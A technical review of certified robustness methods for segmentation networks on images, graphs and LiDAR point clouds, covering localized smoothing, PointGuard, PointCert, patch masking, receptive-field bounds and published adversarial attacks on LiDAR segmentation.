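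Localized smoothing gave better combinations of accuracy and robustness than SegCertify for all networks with a mean IoU above 35.3 percent, with both methods using 10,240 noisy copies per pixel. For example, SegCertify with σ = 0.1 had a mean IoU of 46.3 percent and an average certifiable radius of 0.24. Localized smoothing with noise settings from 0.09 to 0.2 had a mean IoU 6.1 points higher and a radius of 0.25.

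Most of the robustness comes from certifying pixels collectively with a linear program. With noise standard deviations from 0.15 to 1.0, certifying each pixel separately gave no guarantees against perturbations with an l2 norm above 0.45, while the linear program still guaranteed some pixels up to 1.15. The 0.45 limit comes from the sampling, because even if all 10,240 noisy copies agree on a pixel, correcting for 41,500 simultaneous tests limits the provable vote share to about 0.9985, which gives a radius of 2.97 × 0.15, or about 0.45.

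The comparison is much less favourable to localized smoothing when both methods use the same number of noisy copies. Each copy serves only one of the 15 cells, so localized smoothing needed 153,600 copies per image to get 10,240 per pixel, while SegCertify needed only 10,240 per image. When SegCertify also used 153,600 copies, it was mostly better, and localized smoothing kept its lead only for networks with a mean IoU between 52.4 and 57.8 percent or above 60.8 percent. The extra copies raise SegCertify's largest possible radius by 25 percent, from 2.97σ to 3.72σ, and the collective step has to make up for that gain before localized smoothing can do better.

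The method did worse on 50 Cityscapes images, with a 4 by 6 grid and a DeepLabv3 network. Even with 153,600 copies per pixel, and so 24 times as many images in total, it beat SegCertify only for networks with a mean IoU below 21 percent, which are too inaccurate to be useful. When both methods used the same total number of copies, that threshold fell to 11 percent. Schuchardt and colleagues suggest three explanations but did not test which is right. They did not train this network on the localized noise, their rule based on grid distance may not match what the network attends to, and DeepLabv3 may be less local than a U-Net because its spread-out filters cover distant parts of the image. The last explanation would be the most worrying for scene segmentation, since a better noise rule could not fix it.

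The stated 99 percent confidence is also doubtful for the image results. To give each pixel its own radius, Schuchardt and colleagues sort the pixels by votes and compute their bounds with the error probabilities from Holm's correction, which rise from α/N for the first pixel to α for the last. But Holm's proof requires thresholds fixed in advance, and here they depend on the votes. If the pixels' true vote shares differ enough that the order is practically certain, the error probabilities add up to α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N), which for 41,500 pixels is about 11 percent instead of 1. Bonferroni's correction would restore the guarantee and should reduce the radii only slightly. Both methods in the comparison have this problem, so their ranking probably still holds.

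### Graph results

Localized smoothing did better on graphs. Schuchardt and colleagues used APPNP, a network that combines predictions from the whole graph but gives most weight to closely connected nodes. They split the Citeseer citation graph into 5 clusters and deleted more features in clusters with fewer links to the cluster being labelled. They compared this with a smoothing certificate that used the same noise everywhere.

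Against deleted features, localized smoothing reached average certifiable radii up to three times as large as the baseline's, and its most accurate model was about 7 percentage points more accurate than the baseline's. Both methods used the same total number of noisy copies, so localized smoothing had only a fifth as many for each label. The new base certificate explains part of the improvement, since counting individually certified nodes already beat the baseline for up to 15 deletions. But when the baseline also used this certificate, the accuracy gap remained and the localized radii were still much larger.

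The gains were smaller elsewhere. On the Cora-ML graph, increasing the radius by at least 50 percent lowered accuracy by 8.6 points, and increasing it by 20 percent lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. With a six-layer graph convolutional network on Citeseer, the localized models did better against deletions, but some baseline models did better against added features. Schuchardt and colleagues attribute this largely to the base certificate, which is weak against additions when the noise rarely adds features.

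Almost all the computing time goes into running the network on noisy copies. The table gives the average times on an A100 graphics card.

| Test | Noisy copies | Time for the copies | Time per linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, Pascal VOC | 153,600 | 70 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
| DeepLabv3, Cityscapes | 153,600 | 1,204 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| APPNP, Citeseer | 5 million | 1,034 seconds | 10.9 seconds |

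The paper reports 500,000 copies for Citeseer in its main text but 5 million in its list of running times. On Cityscapes, the test with 153,600 copies per pixel would have taken about 8 hours per image at the rate in the table.

### Later work

Since 2024, research on certified segmentation has mostly built on SegCertify rather than localized smoothing, including work by Anani and colleagues and *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025). Massena and colleagues, whose collective bound needs no noise, left localized smoothing out of their comparison because they considered its 1,204 seconds per image too slow. They suggest tightening their bound with information about receptive fields, which would combine the two approaches, but have not done so.

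In *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023), Scholten and colleagues instead add noise only to a random selection of pixels or nodes. They tested this on image and node classification. Work on collective certificates for poisoned training data has also continued, for example in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025). As of October 2026, no published work appears to have extended localized smoothing to larger segmentation networks or to point clouds.

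### Points that cross a cell boundary

We can therefore only infer how localized smoothing would work on point clouds. One difficulty is that strong noise in a distant part of an image changes only the colours there, whereas in a point cloud it moves the points. Points just outside a cell can then land among those that the network is labelling, so the noise would have to increase gradually with distance from the cell.

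A more serious problem is that the proof no longer applies if the attacker moves a point into another cell. A pixel belongs to the same cell whatever its colour, but a point's cell depends on its position, which the attacker can change. A point that crosses a boundary receives a different amount of noise, so the votes on the attacked cloud come from a different distribution than the one in the proof. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) shows that methods whose noise depends on the input lack valid guarantees for this reason. A proof is possible if the noise changes slowly enough with the input, but this restriction gets tighter as the number of coordinates grows, and a LiDAR scan has hundreds of thousands. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) likewise requires the same noise distribution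 for the original and the attacked input.

If a single crossing changes a point's noise from 0.1 to 0.3, the share of votes for a label can change by up to 78 percentage points, which is enough to overturn a 95 percent share. Real networks would rarely react so strongly to one point, but a certificate must cover the worst case.

The proof stays valid if the rule for assigning noise gives each point the same noise on the original cloud and on every cloud the attacker could produce. Using the original cloud's cells for both would meet this condition in theory, but a car that receives an attacked scan does not have the original. Assigning cells by a point's place in the list would not work either, because a point cloud has no fixed order.

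One option is to fix the cell boundaries in space in advance and issue certificates only if no point lies within ε of a boundary, where ε is the l2 budget. No point can then cross a boundary, because none can move further than ε. But road surface runs through every boundary. With cells 10 metres wide, ε = 0.17 metres and evenly spread points, about 7 percent of a scan, or some 8,000 of 120,000 points, would be too close to a boundary.

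The rule becomes practical if the attacker can only move points on one parked car, since only those points have to stay clear of the boundaries. Labels in other cells then gain a lot of protection. With the noise levels and vote share of the two-cell example, an attacker confined to one cell needs a perturbation of l2 size 0.49 to break a certificate in the other cell, compared with 0.164 to break one in the same cell. Certifying this extra protection doesn't require the linear program.

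Another rule assigns points to cells by the direction of the LiDAR pulse that measured them. The sensor records each pulse's direction, so software can arrange the measured distances in a fixed table with one entry per direction, much like the pixels of an image. If the attacker can change distances but not directions, no entry changes cell, and the image version of the proof applies directly. Each cell is a sector of the sensor's view, so a nearby car and the wall behind it may share a cell. The l2 budget also limits the total change in distance to a fraction of a metre, so it does not cover an object placed in front of the sensor, which shortens many of these distances by several metres each.

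## Guarantees against added and removed points

The point cloud certificates described so far assume the attacker doesn't change the number of points, but adding points is an effective attack. In *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, Xiang, Qi and Li (2018) added scattered points to objects from ModelNet40 and made PointNet return a wrong class of their choice every time. Adding a single small shape, such as a ball or a miniature airplane, was enough in 78.8 percent of cases.

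Smoothing with Gaussian noise gives no guarantee against added or removed points. Every noisy copy of a 2,048-point cloud has 2,048 points, but if an attacker adds one point, every noisy copy has 2,049, so the votes on the original cloud put no limit on the votes after the attack. For example, a base model could label every cloud of 2,048 points "chair" and every cloud of 2,049 points "table". The smoothed model's answer would then stay the same however the points were moved, but it would change if one point were added.

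Smoothing's radii are also too small to cover a point that moves right across an object. On ModelNet40 such a move can be as long as 3.46, while a unanimous vote of 10,000 noisy copies with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.0001 gives an l2 radius of about 1.56. Within that radius, the guarantee holds even if movements change which points are neighbours, provided the number of points is fixed, because the smoothing theorem allows any base function. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* is therefore mistaken, for a fixed number of points, in arguing that such changes make smoothing fail even for small movements.

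Two methods for classifying whole objects give guarantees against added and removed points. Both use votes over small parts of the cloud instead of noise, so each changed point can affect only a limited share of the votes.

### PointGuard: votes over random subsets

*PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) repeatedly draws k of a cloud's n points at random and classifies each subset on its own. It predicts the most frequent class. If k is small, few subsets contain a changed point.

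Suppose the attacker adds r points. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k points from n. A random subset of the attacked cloud contains no added point with probability q = C(n, k) / C(n + r, k), and subsets without added points are distributed exactly as before the attack. If the winning class had a share p₁ of the votes and the runner-up p₂, the winner keeps at least q·p₁. The runner-up gets at most q·p₂ + (1 − q), which assumes that it wins every subset with an added point. The winner therefore stays ahead if

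p₁ − p₂ > C(n + r, k) / C(n, k) − 1.

If the attacker removes r points instead, the subsets that contained them disappear, so the winning label can lose votes but the runner-up gains none. If the attacker moves r points, each affected subset can switch its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two votes. Liu and colleagues prove that these bounds are tight.

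Take n = 2,048 and k = 16, with vote shares of 0.8 and 0.1.

| Attack | Condition for the label to hold | Largest r |
|---|---|---|
| Adding r points | C(n + r, k) / C(n, k) − 1 < 0.7 | 68 |
| Removing r points | 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k) < 0.7 | 147 |
| Moving r points anywhere | 2 · (1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)) < 0.7 | 54 |

There are too many subsets to try them all, so Liu and colleagues sample 10,000 and use a lower bound on p₁ and an upper bound on p₂. The certificate therefore has an error probability of 0.0001 per object. They also train the classifier on subsets, because one trained on full clouds performs badly on 16-point subsets.

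On ModelNet40, PointGuard certified the correct class for 69.7 percent of objects when the attacker could move any 30 of the 2,048 points. An undefended PointNet had zero accuracy under an actual attack of that size. For 50, 100 and 150 removed points, PointGuard certified 73.4, 64.3 and 53.5 percent. DUP-Net, a defence that filters out outlying points but gives no guarantees, reached 76.1, 67.7 and 57.7 percent accuracy against one deletion attack. A stronger attack could lower DUP-Net's accuracy but not PointGuard's certified accuracy.

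### PointCert: votes over disjoint groups

A point added to the cloud can appear in many of PointGuard's subsets. *PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) instead places each point in exactly one group. It writes the point's coordinates as text and applies a hash function, a fixed rule that turns text into a random-looking number. The remainder after dividing that number by m is the group number. The classifier labels each of the m groups, and the class with the most votes wins, with ties going to the class listed first.

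Since the groups don't overlap, an added or removed point affects one vote, and a moved point affects at most two, because its hash changes with its position. Let M₁ be the winner's votes and M₂ those of its closest rival, and let e be 1 if the rival wins ties and 0 otherwise. The label holds for up to

t = ⌊(M₁ − M₂ − e) / 2⌋

added or removed points, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For moved points, the divisor is 4. Suppose 400 groups give 250 votes to "chair", 90 to "stool", which wins ties, and 60 to other classes. Then t = ⌊159 / 2⌋ = 79. After 79 added points, "chair" still leads by at least 171 to 169, while an 80th could produce a tie. For moved points the limit is 39.

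The certificate involves no sampling, so it holds with certainty. On ModelNet40 objects of about 10,000 points, with 400 groups of roughly 25 points, PointCert certified the correct class for 79 percent of objects when the attacker could add, remove or move any 50 points. Classifying one object took about half a second. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on ScanObjectNN, a set of scans of real objects, but plotted those results as curves without stating the numbers.

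In the same ModelNet40 comparison, PointGuard certified nothing because of its subset size, k. Zhang and colleagues chose k = 256 so that both methods had similar accuracy without an attack. At that size, 73 percent of subsets contain at least one of 50 moved points, so certification requires a gap between vote shares of about 1.45. The gap cannot exceed 1, so PointGuard would have certified nothing with any classifier. With k = 16, a gap of 0.15 would be enough, although Zhang and colleagues found that very small subsets make PointGuard much less accurate without an attack.

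The hash makes PointCert sensitive to changes that don't affect other methods. Moving every point by a hundredth of a millimetre changes the group of nearly every point and voids the guarantee. Rescaling the object before hashing could do the same, so the grouping should use the coordinates the sensor recorded.

### When every point needs a label

Neither PointGuard nor PointCert carries over directly to segmentation, because a point gets a label only from the subsets that contain it. With PointGuard's settings, a point appears in 1 of every 128 subsets on average, so 10,000 subsets produce only about 78 votes for it. PointGuard's proof still works if we treat a point's label as a function of the other 15 points in the subset. But getting 10,000 votes for each of 2,048 points would take about 1.28 million runs of the network, and the error probability would have to be divided among all the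 points. In PointCert, each point is in one group and gets one vote, which an attacker can change by adding a single point to that group.

Sparse subsets also lose more information in segmentation than in classification. Sixteen points may be enough to recognize an airplane, but they seldom show where the wing meets the body. Splitting a LiDAR scan of 120,000 points into 400 groups leaves each group with 300 points for the whole street. A car covered by 100 points would have none in most groups.

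As of October 2026, no published certificate for point cloud segmentation appears to cover added or removed points. *Provable Defense Against Clustering Attacks on 3D Point Clouds* (Denipitiyage, Ajanthan and colleagues) adapts randomized smoothing to added clusters of points, but for classification. Recent work on LiDAR mostly measures robustness instead of proving it. *ATLAS* (2026) simulated the injection and removal of points against nine object detectors and found that stronger detectors were more robust to removal but less robust to injection. It attributes the weakness to injection partly to a training method that pastes extra objects into scans, which resembles an injection attack. For segmentation, *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026) attacks the range image that some networks use as input, and *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) tests natural faults such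 as missing beams.

### A disjoint-group vote for each point

PointCert's argument can be extended to segmentation if every group votes on every point, including points that it doesn't contain. The construction below does this, but nobody appears to have published or tested the extension.

1. Divide the scan into m groups with a hash function, as in PointCert.
2. Run the segmentation network on each group separately, which gives every point in the group a label.
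3. To label a point at location q, find the point nearest to q in each group and count its label as that group's vote.
4. Return the label with the most votes.

Each vote depends only on q and the points in one group, so an added or removed point changes at most one vote at any location, and a moved point changes at most two. The label at q therefore stays the same for up to ⌊(M₁ − M₂ − e) / 2⌋ added or removed points, or ⌊(M₁ − M₂ − e) / 4⌋ moved ones, where M₁, M₂ and e now refer to the votes at q. For example, if 18 of 21 groups vote "car" and 3 vote "vegetation", the label is guaranteed for up to 7 added or removed points, or 3 moved ones. The guarantee is for a location, so it protects a point only while the point stays there. If the attacker moves the point, it gets the label of its new location, where the vote may differ.

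Instead of copying the nearest point's label, a group could average the class scores of its three nearest points, weighted by distance. The limits stay the same, because the group still supplies one vote. Another option is to insert the unlabelled points into every group and let the network label them there. But if all points are inserted together, an attacker's added point also enters every group and can change every vote. Inserting them one at a time avoids this but needs a separate run for every point and group, which is 2.5 million runs for 21 groups.

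The proof doesn't require a limited receptive field, so it applies to any network. The guarantees are deterministic, so they hold for all points jointly without a correction for multiple tests. Running the network on 21 small groups processes the same number of points as running it once on the full scan.

The method's weakness is accuracy, because each group is sparse. On a surface, the spacing between points in a group grows with the square root of m, the number of groups. If neighbouring points on a car door are 5 centimetres apart, they are about 23 centimetres apart in each of 21 groups and a metre apart in each of 400. Near the edge of an object, the nearest point in a group will often belong to something else. A distant pedestrian covered by 60 points would have about 3 points in each of 21 groups, but none in 86 percent of 400 groups. Those groups would vote with the label of a point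 on the road or a wall, so the pedestrian could be certified as "road". Zhang and colleagues improved classification with a point completion network, which reconstructs a full shape from a group's few points. The same step would be valid here, since the reconstruction depends only on that group, but completing a whole street is much harder than completing a chair.

Using fewer groups preserves more detail but limits the guarantee, because even a unanimous vote among m groups covers fewer than m/2 added points if the rival wins ties. An object placed at the roadside can easily add 500 points. Covering that many would take 1,001 groups, each with only about 120 points to represent the whole scene. Counting changed points is therefore a poor fit for this kind of attack, which changes many points that are close together.

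### Demasked Smoothing: hiding a patch in an image

The corresponding attack on images is an adversarial patch, a rectangle in which the attacker controls every pixel. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura et al., 2022) certifies pixel labels against a patch of known size at an unknown position. Its method, Demasked Smoothing, makes several copies of the image with different parts masked, fills the gaps with an inpainting network and runs an ordinary segmentation network on each copy. Every pixel gets a label from every copy, including those in which it was masked.

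The method has two modes. In recovery mode, it keeps the labels unchanged under attack. Yatsura and colleagues divide the image into columns as wide as the patch and make five masked copies, each showing every fifth column. A patch can overlap at most two neighbouring columns, so it affects at most two copies. If the model predicts the same label for a pixel from all five copies, at least three of those predictions stay the same after any patch attack, so the majority label does not change. In general, if a patch can affect T copies, the method needs at least 2T + 1 copies.

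In detection mode, the attacker may change a label but cannot do so unnoticed. Each mask hides one wide column, and the masks overlap enough that one of them completely covers the patch wherever it is. A pixel passes the check if the unmasked image and all the filled-in copies give it the same label. The copy whose mask covers the patch is identical before and after the attack, so a pixel that passes both times must keep its label. If the attacker changes the label of a pixel that passed before the attack, the pixel fails the check and the system raises an alert.

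The table gives results for a BEiT-B segmentation network on ADE20K, a set of photographs with 150 classes, and for PSPNet on COCO-Stuff-10K.

| Mode | Patch, share of image | Pixels correct and certified, ADE20K | Same, COCO-Stuff-10K | Mean IoU without attack, ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1% | 63.55% | 47.09% | 53.08% |
| Recovery | 0.5% | 46.22% | 29.51% | 24.92% |

Detection doesn't change the network's output, so the mean IoU stays at 53.08 percent, but it raises false alerts on about 20 percent of the correctly labelled pixels in ADE20K. Recovery more than halves the mean IoU, because the inpainting model has reconstructed four fifths of the image that the network labels.

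Results for small objects are much worse than these averages suggest. In recovery mode on ADE20K, the average certified recall (the share of a class's true pixels that are correctly labelled and certified) was 41 percent for large classes such as road and sky, but 13 percent over all classes. A patch can cover a small object completely, leaving nothing in the image to show what was there.

Inpainting the masked regions is essential. On 200 ADE20K images with another network, using black masks instead lowered the share of correct and certified pixels from 63 to 21 percent in detection mode and from 47 to 19 percent in recovery mode. In a related test, a simpler masking method without inpainting labelled most images as mostly "wall". Because walls are common in ADE20K, 28 percent of pixels were still correct and certified, although mean IoU was 0.4 percent. A scan in which most points are road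 could similarly produce a high share of correct and certified points despite poor segmentation.

Recovery certificates have a practical advantage for a car, which may only ever receive the attacked input. Differing by a single patch is a symmetric relation, so a recovery certificate computed on the attacked image guarantees that the clean image would have produced the same label. Detection certificates cannot be used this way, because the argument only holds if the check passes on both images. PointCert's threat model is also symmetric, so its certificate for an attacked point cloud guarantees that the clean one would have produced the same label.

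### Masking a block of space in a scan

We can apply the detection mode to LiDAR by deleting points. Suppose the attacker can add, remove or move any number of points, at any height, inside a square block of ground with side a, but none outside it. If a mask removes all points from a region that contains the block, the masked scan is the same with and without the attack. Nobody appears to have tested this on point clouds, so what follows is again an inference from the image method.

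The masks must be placed so that one of them covers the block wherever it is. In one dimension, masks of width w can start w − a apart for a block of width a. The lemma of Yatsura and colleagues gives the same spacing plus one pixel, because pixels are discrete. A scene of length L then needs ⌈(L − a) / (w − a)⌉ masks, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and a square scene with square masks needs the square of that number. For example, a scene of 100 by 100 metres with a block of 2 metres and masks of 10 metres needs 13² = 169 masks.

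Masking deletes points, and no image-style inpainting model can be relied on to restore a deleted car. A simpler approach is to check each point's label using only the masks that do not cover that point. A mask that contains the block extends at most w − a beyond it, so it cannot cover a point that is more than w − a from the block along at least one of the two ground axes. The check therefore protects the labels of all such points.

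Long strips can replace the squares. If the point is far enough from the block from east to west, a north–south strip can cover the block without covering the point, and an east–west strip does the same for points far enough to the north or south. The number of masks then grows in proportion to the length of the scene instead of its square. For the same scene and block, the numbers are:

| Mask width | Labels protected beyond | Square masks | Strips in both directions |
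|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1 m | 9,604 | 196 |
| 4 m | 2 m | 2,401 | 98 |
| 10 m | 8 m | 169 | 26 |
| 20 m | 18 m | 36 | 12 |

Each mask requires another run of the network, so protecting labels closer to the attack takes more computation. Strips also delete more of the scene than squares, which may cause more false alerts. To pass the check, a point near the end of a car must keep its label even when a strip removes the rest of the car, and many such points will probably fail. Defending against two separate attacked blocks would require masking every pair of strips, which would take 351 runs instead of 26 in the third row.

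A real object also removes the points in its shadow, which lie outside the block, so masks shaped like sectors of the sensor's view would suit physical attacks better. If the object and its shadow fit in a 5-degree sector, 36 masks, each 15 degrees wide and starting 10 degrees apart, cover the full circle. A sector mask removes all points in its directions at any distance, so it can protect only labels more than 10 degrees away from the attacked sector.

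## How far a changed point's influence reaches in LiDAR segmentation networks

Masking can protect distant labels in any network, but it takes dozens of extra runs for every scan. A network with a strict receptive-field radius gives similar protection without them. If the radius is 10 metres, an attacker who rebuilds everything around one parked car cannot change a label more than 10 metres from the nearest changed point. To prove this, we only have to add up how far each layer can spread a change. The radius must hold for every scan the attacker could produce, not only the original one.

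*Adaptive Augmentation-Aware Latent Learning for Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts segmentation networks into point-based, projection-based and voxel-based designs. How each design chooses a point's neighbours largely determines whether a changed point's influence is limited to some radius.

### Adding up the layers of a voxel network

Voxel networks divide space into small cubes, called voxels, and average the features of the points inside each one. A convolution then combines each voxel with those around it. With a kernel of 3, meaning three voxels along each axis, it reaches one voxel in every direction. Strided layers in between merge voxels into larger ones. The stride is the width of a merged voxel counted in original voxels, so a convolution at stride 8 carries information eight original voxels further. Each convolution therefore adds

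(kernel − 1)/2 × stride

voxels to the reach.

Consider a U-shaped network, which merges voxels step by step and then splits them again. Suppose it has 2 convolutions at stride 1, then 4 each at strides 2, 4, 8 and 16, and on the way back 4 each at strides 8, 4, 2 and 1. If every kernel is 3, the reach is

2·1 + 4·(2 + 4 + 8 + 16) + 4·(8 + 4 + 2 + 1) = 182 voxels

in each direction along every axis. With voxels of 5 centimetres, that is 9.1 metres.

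The layers that change the stride extend the reach slightly. If they merge and split fixed blocks of two voxels per side, a label's voxel may lie at the edge of its block, and the whole block affects it. This adds at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 voxels, which brings the reach to 197 voxels, or 9.85 metres. If the strided layers have a kernel of 3 instead, they add 30 voxels, and the reach is 10.6 metres.

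These distances apply to each axis separately, so the receptive field is a box. A changed point 9.85 metres north and 9.85 metres east of a labelled point can affect its label, although the two points are almost 14 metres apart.

The example closely matches a published design. *Searching Efficient 3D Architectures with Sparse Point-Voxel Convolution* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes MinkowskiNet, a widely used voxel network, with 5-centimetre voxels that four downsampling layers enlarge to 0.8 metres. NVIDIA's documentation page *MinkUNet* lists two residual blocks in each of the eight stages of MinkUNet18, the smallest version. A basic residual block normally contains two convolutions with a kernel of 3, which gives the example's four convolutions per stage. The opening layers add 2 voxels of reach whether they are two convolutions with a kernel of 3 or one with a kernel of 5.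 The two networks are probably the same, since the largest MinkowskiNet tested in the paper has 21.7 million parameters and MinkUNet18 has about 22 million.

The same calculation gives very different reaches for the larger versions. The table omits the strided layers and is based on the assumption that every version has the same opening layers.

| Version | Blocks per stage on the way down | Parameters | Reach in voxels | Reach with 5 cm voxels |
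|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinkUNet18 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 22 million | 182 | 9.1 m |
| MinkUNet34 | 2, 3, 4, 6 | 38 million | 350 | 17.5 m |
| MinkUNet50 | 2, 3, 4, 6 | 52 million | 176 | 8.8 m |
| MinkUNet101 | 2, 3, 4, 23 | 83 million | 448 | 22.4 m |

MinkUNet50 is larger than MinkUNet34 but reaches only half as far, because its blocks contain a single convolution with a kernel of 3 between two with a kernel of 1. Most of the reach comes from the coarsest voxels. Removing the stride-16 stage and the stride-8 stage after it from the example reduces the reach from 182 to 86 voxels, or 4.3 metres. With only two downsampling steps, the reach is 38 voxels, or 1.9 metres.

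Tang and colleagues' own network, SPVCNN, adds a second branch that processes each point separately. It carries features from voxels to points by interpolating between the eight nearest voxels, which adds at most one voxel of reach at the current stride. Judging from their description of where this happens, the extra reach is about 22 voxels, or 1.1 metres, so SPVCNN also has a strict radius.

Sparse convolutions skip empty voxels, so information can only travel through voxels that contain points. A wide enough gap in the original scan therefore blocks the influence of an attacker who can only remove points. An attacker who can add points can bridge the gap, so their influence can extend across the network's full receptive field.

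### Other ways to choose neighbours

KPConv, a point-based network, combines each point with all others inside a fixed radius, so its reach is roughly the sum of its convolution radii. Between layers, it thins out the cloud by replacing the points in each grid cell with their average. For example, suppose the grid cells start at 6 centimetres and double four times, each radius is 2.5 cells, and each of the five levels has two convolutions. The radii then add up to 9.3 metres. The averaging and the layers that restore the original points add somewhat more. Capping the number of neighbours does not extend the reach if the network keeps the closest ones, because the choice then depends only on points within the radius.

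PointNet++ also groups points within fixed radii, but it chooses the centres of these groups by farthest-point sampling, which starts from one point and repeatedly adds the point farthest from all those already chosen. For example, if three centres are chosen from points at positions 0, 4, 5 and 10 on a line, starting at 0, the procedure picks 10 and then 5. If an attacker adds a point at 20, it picks 20 and then 10, so 5 is no longer a centre. In a LiDAR scan, a single added point can change the choice of centres on the other side of the street, so PointNet++ has no strict radius of influence.

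An attacker who removes points can extend the reach of a network that connects each point to its k nearest neighbours, but added points can only bring those neighbours closer. If a point has its k neighbours within a distance r on the original scan, an added point further away than r has no effect on it in one layer. With L layers the limit is (2ᴸ − 1) · r, because an added point inside the neighbourhood has neighbours of its own. For r = 0.3 metres and four layers, the limit is 4.5 metres. This limit assumes that the network doesn't resample the cloud between layers. It doesn't hold if the network looks for neighbours with similar features instead of nearby positions, as Dynamic Graph CNN does, because a similar point may be anywhere in the scan.

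Projection-based networks apply ordinary image convolutions to a range image, which has one pixel per laser direction. Neighbouring pixels can be far apart in space, for example when a lamp post 5 metres from the sensor stands in front of a wall at 50 metres. A changed point's influence therefore has no useful limit in metres, but it can have a strict limit in angle. With 2,048 pixels around the full circle, each one covers 0.176 degrees, so a reach of 182 pixels corresponds to 32 degrees in each direction. A cardboard sign 30 centimetres wide and 10 metres away covers about 1.7 degrees. Even if it hides everything behind it, it can only affect labels within about 66 degrees, so labels in the other 294 degrees are unaffected at any distance.

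Cylinder3D divides space into cells by angle, distance from the sensor and height. A changed point's influence extends only a certain number of cells, and the cells get wider with distance from the sensor. If the cells are one degree wide, a reach of 182 cells in each direction would cover the full circle, so a difference in angle alone would not protect any point.

Point Transformer V3 sorts all the points along a curve through space, cuts the sequence into groups of about 1,024 points, and lets the points in each group exchange information. If an attacker adds one point at the start of the sequence, every later point shifts by one place, so each later group loses its last point to the next group and gains one from the group before. A scan of 120,000 points has about 117 groups, and one added point can alter all of them slightly. The effect on each group may be small, so the network is at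 best approximately local. Cutting the groups along fixed boundaries in space would remove this problem.

WaffleIron, another point-based network, repeatedly flattens the scan onto planes and applies image convolutions there. Flattening onto a vertical plane can combine points from opposite ends of the street, so a changed point's influence has no strict radius in this network either.

| Network design | Neighbours of a point | Strict radius in metres |
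|---|---|---|
| MinkUNet, SPVCNN | Nearby voxels on a fixed grid | Yes |
| KPConv | Points within a fixed distance | Yes, with a fixed grid for thinning |
| PointNet++ | Groups around farthest-point samples | No |
| Nearest-neighbour graph | The k closest points | Only against added points |
| Range image | Adjacent laser directions | No, but a strict angle |
| Point Transformer V3 | Points close together in one long sequence | No |

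### Steps that connect the whole scan

A "yes" in the table applies only to the network's layers. The surrounding software can still make every label depend on the whole scan, often through steps that papers barely mention.

Centring a scan lets one changed point affect all the others. Suppose the software moves the average position of the points to the origin, and an attacker moves one of 120,000 points by 60 metres along one axis. The average shifts by half a millimetre, so every point moves by that much relative to the voxel grid. With 5-centimetre voxels, about 1 percent of the points, or roughly 1,200, end up in a different voxel along that axis. Rescaling the scan by its furthest point causes the same problem.

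Software also often subtracts the smallest coordinate so that voxel numbers start from zero. An attacker who places one point just outside the edge of the scan then shifts every voxel number by one. If the software subtracts after rounding, the original voxels keep their contents, but the merged voxels don't, which changes the input to the coarser layers throughout the scan. For example, voxels 6 and 7 form one block at stride 2, but the shift moves their contents to voxels 7 and 8, which belong to different blocks.

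A cap on the total number of points has a similar effect. If the software keeps 100,000 points and drops the rest, an attacker who adds 500 points can change which of the original points it drops, anywhere in the scene. A cap per voxel would avoid this. Within the network, global pooling, attention over the whole scan and normalization with averages computed from the current scan all mean that a changed point can affect labels at any distance, as PointNet's global maximum does.

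Most of these steps are easy to replace. The LiDAR sensor supplies coordinates relative to itself, and the software can keep them and fix the voxel grid in advance. Deleting every point beyond the calculated reach and rerunning the network can expose overlooked connections. If the remaining scores change by more than rounding differences, some step connects distant points. Unchanged scores are evidence that no step does, but not proof, because another scan could still reveal a connection.

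### Influence inside the limit

Most influence probably comes from much closer than the calculated reach. We can estimate this by tracing information backwards from a label and assuming that each convolution moves it one voxel left, one voxel right or not at all, with equal probability. In the 182-voxel example, the final position then has a standard deviation of about 34 voxels, or 1.7 metres, along each axis, and more than 99 percent of the paths stay within 5 metres. This estimate is rough because a trained network weights its paths unequally and its shortcut connections shorten many of them. An attacker can also search for the rare distant changes that do affect the label, so the certificate has to use the full reach.

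Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against LiDAR Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, tested how much they could change a network's labels only by adding a few ordinary objects to the scene. Their two goals were to make the network label a parked car as something else and to make it label the road ahead as vegetation. *On Adversarial Robustness of Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation* (2021) describes their work as the only earlier attack on point cloud segmentation known to its authors.

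Their simulations used 20 scenes for each goal from SemanticKITTI, a public collection of labelled street scans. They added five clusters of points, each up to 30 centimetres across, in a 45-by-45-metre square in front of the sensor. The table shows the percentage of targeted points that received the attacker's intended label.

| Network | Parked car hidden | Road surface changed |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 82 | 78 |
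| SqueezeSeg (range image) | 77 | 66 |
| Cylinder3D | 72 | 63 |
| PointNet++ | 69 | 60 |
| PointASNL | 62 | 58 |

Objects at random positions had little effect, so ordinary clutter is much less harmful than objects at chosen positions. It was also harder to keep one arrangement of objects effective while the sensor moved. The share of points hidden on parked cars was 83 percent over 5 consecutive scans and 55 percent over 30. For the road surface, it fell from 78 to 36 percent.

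Zhu and colleagues repeated the test with a real car, a real sensor and three pieces of cardboard. They drove towards the parked car from 20 metres to 5 metres away and ran PointNet on 70 scans. On average, 97.7 percent of the car's points were mislabelled, and the car disappeared completely in more than three quarters of the scans. The attack worked better from a distance, hiding the car completely in 44 of 47 scans taken beyond 10 metres but in only 12 of 23 taken closer.

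Zhu and colleagues don't report the distances between the objects and the labels that changed. We can infer an upper limit for PointNet and PointNet++, because they split each scene into blocks of 15 by 15 metres and ran these two networks on each block separately. If no earlier step connected the blocks, an object could only affect labels in its own block, so the changed labels were at most 15 metres from the object along each axis, or about 21 metres diagonally. The real distances may have been much shorter. It would be useful to insert an object into many scans and record the distance to every label that changes.

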